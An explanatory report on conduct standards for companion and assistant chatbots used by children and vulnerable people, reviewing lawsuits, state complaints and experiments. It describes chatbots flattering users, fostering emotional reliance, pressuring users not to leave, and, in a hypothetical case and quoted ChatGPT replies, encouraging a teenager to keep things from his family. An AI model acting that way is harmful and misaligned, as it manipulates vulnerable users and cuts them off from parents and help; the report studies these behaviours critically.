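# Minimum Conduct Standards for AI Systems Used by Children and Other Vulnerable People

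## How rules on conduct differ from rules on content

Minimum conduct standards for AI systems are rules on how a chatbot may treat its user, including whether it may pose as a friend, declare love, flatter, object when the user wants to leave, or invite the user to rely on it for comfort. They apply mostly to children and other vulnerable users, meaning people at greater risk of harm because of age, illness, disability, isolation or a temporary crisis. The usual way to make a chatbot safe for children was to block certain material, such as sexual text or instructions for self-harm. Legislators began to write rules about the relationship as well after several users, some of them teenagers, died by suicide following long and intimate exchanges with chatbots. By the end of July 2026, sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study that the Joint Commission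 on Technology and Science (JCOTS) prepared for Virginia's legislature.

### Companion chatbots and the people who use them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user across many sessions. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI offer characters with names and temperaments, which a user can keep as friends or romantic partners. OpenAI and Google present ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose assistants, but people also turn to them for emotional support. Assistants seem to provide most of the emotional support people get from AI. JCOTS cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of the people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that policy should not separate the two kinds of product, although it also cites tests in which companion products handled simulated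 teenage crises far worse than the assistants did.

Estimates of how many young people use chatbots in this way depend heavily on the question asked. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). JED's question is much broader. For example, a 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He fits JED's description, but might well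 have answered no to Pew. Even the narrower measures include a great many people. Researchers at RAND and Harvard, whose survey JCOTS cites, estimated that about 5.4 million young Americans had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States. A third had used AI as a companion. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion also had human friends. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds have used one, a figure that covers all kinds of use.

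Adults turn to chatbots for comfort less often. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of people aged 18 to 29 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

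### What makes a chatbot act like a friend

Each of these products runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model alone has no fixed character and no memory of anyone. Whatever resembles friendship comes largely from what developers and operators add to it (the operator is the company that makes the chatbot available to users).

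A persona comes from further training and from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. If the instructions describe a shy, funny seventeen-year-old who has missed the user all day, the model produces what such a character would probably write. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how companion apps use both methods to keep a character consistent, often adding an avatar or a voice. It also notes that ordinary assistants write in the first person, which already encourages users to treat them as people.

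Persistent memory gives the user and the AI system a shared past. The software saves old messages, or short notes on them, and adds the relevant ones to the text that the model processes before its next reply. If the software saves a note that a girl quarrelled with her sister on Sunday, the system can ask about her sister on Tuesday.

A chatbot can use notifications to start a conversation. For example, when a user has been silent for two days, the software has the model write a message and sends it to the user's phone. If the message comes from a named character and mentions a quarrel the user had with their sister, it reads like a friend getting in touch rather than a reminder from a calendar app.

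Training on user approval is harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. The comparisons record what people liked at that moment, not whether they were better off a month later. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the process tends to produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, praising them or validating them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. JCOTS traces sycophancy to this kind of training and adds that such risks can arise without any developer intending them.

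All four have good uses. Memory spares a dyslexic child from explaining the dyslexia every evening, and JCOTS notes that the follow-up questions that keep people talking can also help them learn to use the system. But an operator that earns more when people spend more hours on its system has a reason to increase all four, and they strengthen one another.

### A conversation that passes every filter

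A content rule governs what a single output may contain. Examples include bans on sexual material for minors and on text that encourages self-harm. A conduct standard governs how the system may behave towards a user over an interaction or relationship, whatever the topic.

Ewan is 14 and has just changed schools. In September he starts using a chatbot for his chemistry homework. On the third evening he mentions that he eats lunch alone, and the chatbot replies kindly that this sounds hard and that it is good he said so. It saves this detail and messages him the next afternoon to ask how lunch went. By the second week he is there most nights, showing the chatbot a comic he is drawing, and it praises every page. In the third week he complains that nobody at school gets his jokes. The chatbot answers that it gets them, and that it may understand him better than people who only pass him in the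 corridor. When he says he is off to bed, it says it was just about to share an idea for the next chapter, and he stays another forty minutes. A few nights later, when he says goodnight, it replies that it is always quiet without him. In the fourth week his mother asks who he keeps texting, and he asks the chatbot what to tell her. It suggests that he need not explain, that some friendships last longer when other people are not picking them apart, and that these talks can stay between the two of them.

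Operators usually enforce content rules with a classifier, a program that scores each message for material such as sex, violence, self-harm and drugs, and blocks any message that scores too high. Every message Ewan received would score close to zero, and those scores would be correct by the classifier's criteria. Nearly every message would be innocent in some other setting. A novelist's assistant may offer an idea for the next chapter, and a good counsellor may tell a teenager that some things are private. The messages are a problem because of their order and their recipient. They moved from praise to a claim of special understanding, then to small penalties for leaving, then to secrecy, and they went to a boy who had few people to check them against. If an adult volunteer at Ewan's school had sent him the same messages, the school would have called his mother long before the fourth week.

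Conduct rules and content rules differ in more than the length of text they cover. A single message can break a conduct standard, such as a rule that a chatbot must never advise a child to hide the chats from a parent. Looking at a longer exchange reveals conduct that no single message shows. It therefore helps to ask of any rule whether someone applying it would have to inspect one message or a longer exchange.

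| Unit | What the inspector looks at | What turns up in Ewan's case | A typical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One reply | Nothing, under a content rule; the advice on secrecy, under a conduct standard that forbids it | No sexual material for minors |
| Conversation | One session, from greeting to goodbye | A reason to stay, offered just as he was leaving | No discouraging a user from ending the chat |
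| Relationship | Weeks of sessions | Nightly use, growing claims of closeness, a parent shut out | No fostering of emotional reliance |
| Product feature | Settings, system prompts, training goals | Saved facts that feed unprompted messages | No unprompted messages to minors |

Emotional reliance, in the third row, is how much a person turns to an AI system for emotional support and for managing feelings. Overreliance is reliance that risks harm.

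Rules can apply to messages, relationships or product features, and each choice has drawbacks. Software can check messages easily, but it misses some of the risky ones. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies on young people and AI, cites a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky exchanges. Judging a relationship means reading weeks of a child's private messages and deciding when closeness became too close, and sensible readers may disagree about that. An inspector can check a product feature without reading anyone's chats, which makes feature rules attractive to regulators, but these rules can block helpful uses along with harmful ones. A ban on memory for minors would have stopped the message about lunch, but it would also make the dyslexic child explain again the next day.

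### Three kinds of measure

Fraser and colleagues compared rules from late 2025: an Australian industry code, laws in New York and California, and the measures OpenAI had voluntarily adopted for ChatGPT. They sorted what they found into three kinds.

"Locks and blocks" limit access and content. A lock keeps some users out or gives them a restricted version, and depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A block stops certain outputs. Relational measures address the relationship between the user and the system. Examples include regularly reminding users that they are talking to a machine and, when a user is in acute distress, switching to a less emotive model or alerting a parent. Accountability duties make the operator answer to somebody outside the company through complaint channels, annual reports to a regulator, or a private right of action,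 which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public authority.

Blocks are content rules, and conduct standards fall mostly among the relational measures. Some measures fit more than one category. A rule that switches off romantic personas for everyone under 18 works as a lock but aims at the relationship, and an annual report can concern either content or conduct. Still, the scheme shows what would and would not have helped Ewan. A working age check might have put him in a version of the product without the notifications. A block would have had nothing to act on, and the reminder would have repeated something he already knew. Fraser and colleagues argue that people can feel strongly attached to a chatbot while fully aware of what it is, so reminders are worth having because they are easy to provide, but they cannot be relied on for much. Accountability measures would have given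 his mother somewhere to complain, but her complaint would be more effective if she could name a standard that the chatbot had broken.

None of the regimes Fraser and colleagues studied combined all three kinds well. They rate the Australian code as strong on locks, blocks and accountability but weak on relationships. OpenAI's measures did the most on relationships but gave outsiders no way to enforce them.

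Fraser and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to relational measures. Nobody speaks of "dependency" when a teenager texts a best friend every night, so the law needs a reason to use that word when the friend is software. They concede that the frequency of true dependency is unsettled, but reply that isolation and deep attachment to the chatbot recur in the gravest cases, and that harm this serious justifies acting before anyone knows how common it is. Another answer is that many conduct standards need no theory of dependency. A regulator need not decide whether a child is addicted to a company's product before forbidding that product to make the child feel guilty for going to bed.

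Fraser and colleagues would go beyond all three kinds and place a general duty of care on operators, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They expect companies to demand precise limits on their liability, and they point to the United Kingdom, where a broad duty of care for online platforms became a list of fairly specific rules. They regard that as a loss. A specific rule is more useful than a general duty to an engineer who has to decide what the chatbot should write when Ewan says goodnight, and the general duty would mainly help in cases that the rule-makers had failed to foresee.

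Suicide is the subject on which content and conduct are hardest to separate. A ban on describing methods is a content rule, since a classifier can apply it to one message. But the New York and California laws of 2025 also require operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. That is a rule on conduct, because it governs how the operator responds to what the user wrote. Fraser and colleagues discuss it among the blocks, and put more active steps, such as alerting a parent, among the relational measures. Suppose Ewan writes one night that he is tired of everything, and the chatbot replies that it will always be there for him and that he need not worry his mother. The reply doesn't mention death. Whether it is kind or dangerous depends on what he meant, what he has written over the past month, and whether anyone else knows. Fraser and colleagues estimate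 from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week, so an operator will meet this case constantly. A law on suicide needs both the ban on describing methods and the duty to respond well, and it will have to enforce them by different means.

### Two ideas of vulnerability

Most of these rules single somebody out for extra protection. They can do so on either of two ideas of who is vulnerable.

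The more familiar view is that vulnerability belongs to groups, such as children, older people, and people with a mental illness or a disability. Saha and colleagues, for instance, treat everyone under 18 as an "at-risk user" because, they argue, developmental, social and institutional conditions expose young people to more harm and leave them with less power against those who design the technology. This view has practical appeal for lawmakers because an operator can in principle establish a user's date of birth before the first message, and a court can later find out whether the operator tried.

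Groups are a rough guide, however. JCOTS quotes guidance from the American Psychological Association that age "is not a foolproof marker for maturity", and that isolation, trauma, temperament and many other factors lead adolescents to react differently to the same thing. A law that protected only children and older people would also miss the adults most likely to use chatbots for companionship. Pew Research Center found that 7% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use them this way, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over.

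On the other view, vulnerability is a condition that anyone may enter and leave. Fraser and colleagues take this view from the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who holds that everybody is vulnerable to a degree that changes with relationships and circumstances. A 45-year-old accountant might use a chatbot for spreadsheets in January, lose his wife in March, and by April be talking to it until three in the morning. A year later he may be back to spreadsheets. He belongs to no protected group at any point. Loneliness is not a reliable sign either, since Fraser and colleagues find it neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense attachment to a chatbot. In the Gallup survey that Gault describes, the lack of a trusted adult outside the family was the one thing that stood out about young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it asked about, and no identity document records that lack.

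The second idea clearly describes people better, but it is much harder to write into a rule, because a legal duty has to begin at a particular moment. The operator can infer the accountant's state only from what he types, and Fraser and colleagues report that OpenAI admits reliable detection of distress is the bottleneck. An operator may send a helpline number to a man with a dark sense of humour and miss a boy who hides his misery. Detection also requires monitoring everybody's state of mind to find the few in trouble, which gives very intimate data to a company that may profit from attachment. If the accountant later sues, the court must decide what the operator ought to have noticed and when.

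Virginia's legislature considered a bill of each type in 2026 and sent both to JCOTS for study. The House bill applied to a fixed group, people under 18, and would have barred them from companion chatbots capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. The Senate bill mentioned minors in its title but contained no operative provision for them. It would have required large operators to identify when any user was developing emotional dependence and to take steps to reduce the risk. Operators could tell from the House bill whom it covered, but under the Senate bill they would have had to set and defend their own threshold for dependence, such as a number of late nights spent chatting.

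A rule that applies to all users avoids the difficulty of identifying who is vulnerable. For example, a rule against discouraging users from leaving protects a recently bereaved person without requiring the operator to know about the death. Saha and colleagues argue that systems which protect the people least able to protect themselves tend to make everyone safer. However, adults who knowingly want a clingy character would lose it. JCOTS tries to accommodate them by recommending that the law protect all users from extreme harms and, below that threshold, allow settings that suit people's preferences.

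## The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT

The first people to challenge this kind of conduct in court were parents of teenagers who had died. They had no chatbot law to cite, so they used older law on product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Two of their cases, one against Character.AI and one against OpenAI, introduced many of the arguments that state governments now use.

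### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its key engineers. Her son Sewell had begun using the app shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged that he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*.

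Part of her case concerned content, namely sexual conversations and some characters' remarks about suicide, but much of the rest concerned the app's conduct. She alleged that the app posed as a real person and as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also alleged that Sewell became so dependent on it that he behaved unlike himself whenever he could not use it, and that he lost sleep, grew depressed and did worse at school. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports her explanation that developers deliberately make such systems seem human to blur fiction and reality.

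Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would give her a remedy. The company argued that software is not a product and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred every one of Garcia's claims. According to a commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company had a great deal of precedent on its side, since courts had often thrown out suits that blamed media companies for speech said to have led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote, and that a court order to redesign the app would take away that right.

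### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They describe a friendship rather than a romance, which developed on a general-purpose assistant.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam practical information about suicide and wrote a note for him. They also describe conduct closer to what happened to Ewan. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a later suit against OpenAI, quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to, and offered their chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you". Law Commentary's *Parents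 Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* reports that in another exchange it described itself as "Still your friend". The Raines attribute all this to design choices that favoured agreement and validation. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, reports that they also blame memory and human-like cues.

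The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged Adam's messages for self-harm and that nothing happened as a result. If so, the content filter detected the subject, but the system lacked a rule on how to respond. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family points out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

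On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. In its formal answer that November, it denied responsibility, attributed the death to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, and said the system had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' account and OpenAI's could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and, a few messages later, discourage the user from telling his family. The Raines' claims have not been tested at trial.

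### How older law applies to a chatbot

Suppose that Ewan had come to serious harm and that his mother sued the operator. She would have four main routes.

Product liability for defective design is "strict", so she would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, but she would have to prove that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. The Florida Attorney General relies on three tests for a defect: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whether its risks outweighed its benefits, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. The last test suits a case about conduct because the better design is often easy to describe. For example, when Ewan says goodnight, the chatbot could reply "goodnight" and say nothing more.

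A negligence claim concerns the company's behaviour rather than the product. Ewan's mother would have to prove that the operator owed him reasonable care, failed to provide it, and thereby caused a harm it could have foreseen. Operators contest foreseeability. OpenAI, which is being sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Persistent memory makes that argument harder to sustain, because a company that stores what users tell its chatbot to make it more personal will struggle to persuade a jury that it had no way of knowing. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT went on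 validating him.

A failure-to-warn claim requires a danger that the operator knew or should have known about, no adequate warning, and reason to think that a warning would have changed what happened. The Shamblin plaintiffs argue that a warning about psychological dependency would have made him more sceptical and prompted help from real people. Garcia stated that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a sharply critical legal commentary, Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning addressed to the app's users. Even a successful claim does little for conduct standards, because an operator can meet the duty to warn by adding a notice, without changing how the chatbot behaves.

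The fourth route is consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive practices. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Garcia pointed to characters that insisted they were real people and others labelled "Therapist" or "Psychologist". Goldman replies that these claims and labels were part of the fiction, not advertisements for it.

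Florida's law also forbids unfair practices. Under the test the Florida Attorney General cites, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An unfairness claim fits relational conduct better than a deception claim does, since Ewan always knew he was writing to a machine.

### The ruling in the Setzer case

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that, although the characters' words may have harmed Sewell, his exchanges with them were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". These alleged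 defects included missing age checks and the lack of a way to report characters.

Her distinction resembles the one between content and conduct but doesn't match it exactly. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but a character's declaration of love is both expression and the result of decisions about personas and training. Goldman calls the line illusory because nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it does, and he regards the design itself as expression that the First Amendment protects. His objection is strong against a rule that forbids a character to say "I love you", but much weaker against a rule on late-night notifications, which an operator could obey without changing what any character writes. Plaintiffs who want to avoid the speech problem therefore have a reason to challenge product features first.

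Conway did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it is "at this stage", and faulted the defendants for failing to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Courthouse News overstated this as a finding that language models are not speech. She also held that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, the Free Speech Center reports, so the company kept part of its defence.

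Goldman finds Conway's doubt that a chatbot's output is speech indefensible. He argues that words strung together are speech and that the real question is who the speaker is. Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but Garcia had sued companies, which do have them. Goldman also points to an Illinois case in which parents alleged that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court rejected the claim, reasoning partly that people do not lose their freedom of expression because the expression is effective. Conway did not discuss that decision. The contrast suggests that another judge could easily have ended Garcia's case on the same facts.

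The negligence, failure-to-warn and deceptive-practice claims also survived. Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the defendants' conduct was not outrageous in the legal sense and that any such conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother. She let the claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had made a component of a defective product. Goldman warns that this theory could make any developer liable for whatever others build on its model. Developers' responsibility for what others build also matters for conduct standards, because a company that trains a model to seek approval may never deal with the child who talks to it.

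After the ruling, each side could demand evidence from the other. Garcia's lawyers wanted to question executives about what they knew of the risks and when, according to MLex, a legal news service. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, explains that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal immediately. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families. No jury weighed the evidence, and no higher court reviewed Conway's statements about products or speech. Other judges may find her order persuasive but don't have to follow it.

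### State governments sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The complaint leads with the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and its ten counts also include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the health or safety of the community at large). The unfair practices it alleges include a design that promotes "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and one that feigns human emotions to win users' trust. It separately alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language is deceptive.

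The evidence for this part of the case is uneven. The Florida Attorney General cites a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That shows little unless we know what users asked, since "yes" is the right answer to many questions. Allan Brooks's experience is stronger evidence. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he was making a historic mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida alleges that ChatGPT also told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one immediately. This is one extreme case, but it connects flattery to revenue more directly than any statistic in the complaint.

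Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders to stop the unlawful practices. Its requests are most precise where a written rule already exists. It spells out five duties for handling the data of children under 13, all taken from federal privacy rules, such as obtaining a parent's verifiable consent. It also asks the court to forbid practices involving feigned emotion and compulsive use, but does not say how a compliant chatbot would talk.

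Attorneys general from a group of other states had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under their own consumer protection laws. They share lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in their complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI falsely told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to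 *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026).

These complaints cover much more than relationships, including bad tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states seek penalties, damages, court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, and limits on models that can improve themselves. A court could rule for the states on several of these grounds without deciding how a chatbot should treat a lonely teenager.

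Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act, seeking at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards. In *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), the state's justice department describes ChatGPT as designed to seem human and to draw children into emotional dependence. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no particular incident in the state had prompted the case, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

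OpenAI replied to the eight states that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers, including measures to reduce exposure to self-harm and sexual material, and reminders to take a break. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures describe typical users rather than the unusual ones the lawsuits are about. If one teenager in fifty spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

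The company has a better point about timing. Fortune acknowledges that the states' allegations may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But Oregon alleges that young users can easily get around that version's new safeguards, and that the product failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

### Lawsuits as a source of standards

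The main advantage of litigation is that it doesn't have to wait for a legislature. Florida's attorney general applied a general law on unfair trade to chatbots' feigned affection, and within six months nine more states had brought similar claims. Courts can also make companies hand over documents. Outsiders can see that a chatbot flatters people, but only internal records will show whether its developers measured how this affected the time users stayed, and what they decided after seeing the results. Those records would greatly help a regulator write a conduct standard, unless the parties settle first and keep them private.

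A private suit, however, generally needs a serious injury. In the earlier story, Ewan lost some sleep and stopped confiding in his mother. Few lawyers would take his case because he didn't die and has no diagnosis, although the conduct was the same as it would have been if he had died. State attorneys general are freer to act early, as Oregon's suit shows.

Families must also prove causation. Fraser and colleagues call the known deaths "sentinel events", meaning cases that reveal a plausible way for serious harm to occur, and they caution that such cases do not establish that chatbots cause suicide in general. A court only has to decide whether a chatbot caused one person's death, but that is still hard when the person was already in distress and the chatbot sometimes recommended help. Causation is harder to prove for conduct than for content, because a jury can more easily see how a particular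 piece of dangerous information contributed to a death than how three months of flattery did.

Deception claims partly avoid this problem, because a state can show that a promise of safety misled parents without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. But a company that loses a deception claim can comply by promising less. Only a finding that the conduct itself was unfair, or that the design was defective, would require it to change how the chatbot behaves.

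Most large cases end in a settlement, and how much a settlement adds to conduct standards depends on who signs it. Garcia's settlement gave other operators no rule to follow. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Those terms amount to a code of conduct, but they bind only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI now says it wants policies covering "the entire AI industry". A rule of that scope has to come from a legislature or a regulator, and California has since named a chatbot law after Adam Raine.

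## What experiments show about relational behaviour, and how it can be measured

The lawsuits depend on whether a chatbot's affection, flattery or clinging contributed to a death, but a court can examine only one person's case. Researchers can randomly assign people to a warm chatbot or a plain one, so that any reliable difference between the groups comes from the chatbot and not from the kind of person who seeks it out. However, no ethics board would let them give a lonely 14-year-old a possessive chatbot for six months. The evidence on conduct therefore consists of short experiments, mostly with adults; some longer studies in which people decided how much to chat; and the accounts of users who became attached.

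### A warm chatbot and a plain one

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested two styles of chatbot reply on 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two short conversations, in random order, in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot says it hates that this happened and that it cares, and promises to be there to listen at any time. The "transparent" chatbot is also kind, but says that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students experience. The conversations are almost the same length, and in both the chatbot encourages the pupil to raise the matter with the group.

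Of the 253 children who chose one style or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Parents also preferred the relational chatbot, but by a smaller margin (53.4% against 28.8%). On five-point scales, the children felt closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83), trusted it more and found it more human. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference in helpfulness, which would mean that a chatbot could drop the affection without becoming less helpful. That conclusion is shaky, since the average helpfulness scores (4.29 and 3.88) differed more than the trust scores (3.95 and 3.64).

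The children who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, by their parents' account, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Their friendships were also weaker than those of children who liked both styles equally. Kim and colleagues conclude that warmth appeals most to vulnerable adolescents. The anxiety scores allow a milder interpretation. On a scale where 50 is the national average, the children who preferred the relational chatbot scored 51.3, which is close to average, and the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one scored 44.9, which is unusually low.

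The experiment is good evidence that style changes a child's impression of a chatbot. It doesn't show which phrases are responsible, because the two versions differed in several ways, including first-person speech, promises and disclaimers. The children also read someone else's conversation, about 175 words long, rather than having their own, so any closeness they felt to the chatbot is weak evidence that they would come to rely on one every night.

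### Four weeks with ChatGPT, and two weeks without it

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

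People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started. This result is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose marriage is failing, for example, may both chat more and grow lonelier. Across the whole sample, loneliness fell very slightly, as did time with other people. Fang and colleagues accept that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

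The randomised comparisons are more favourable to warmth. For a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could choose their topics freely. These comparisons hold time constant, but the engaging voice kept people talking longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so they leave out one way it might do harm. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, and most participants had never tried a companion app.

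For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked more than thirty assistants on the participants' browsers. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, a difference in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or wider wellbeing.

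This result is causal, but it is weak evidence about simulated friendship. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends or colleagues what they would otherwise have asked an AI. If the effect arises because people ask a chatbot instead of each other, even a businesslike chatbot would make its users slightly lonelier, and no conduct standard would prevent it.

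### When the user says goodbye

Whenever Ewan went to bed, his chatbot gave him a reason to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when users try to leave. In three sets of chat logs, they found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

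The researchers then audited six companion apps, with the language model GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. In five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. In some replies the companion character complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to be hurt, or tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie. In a few, it described holding the user back by force. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced no replies that pressured the user to stay.

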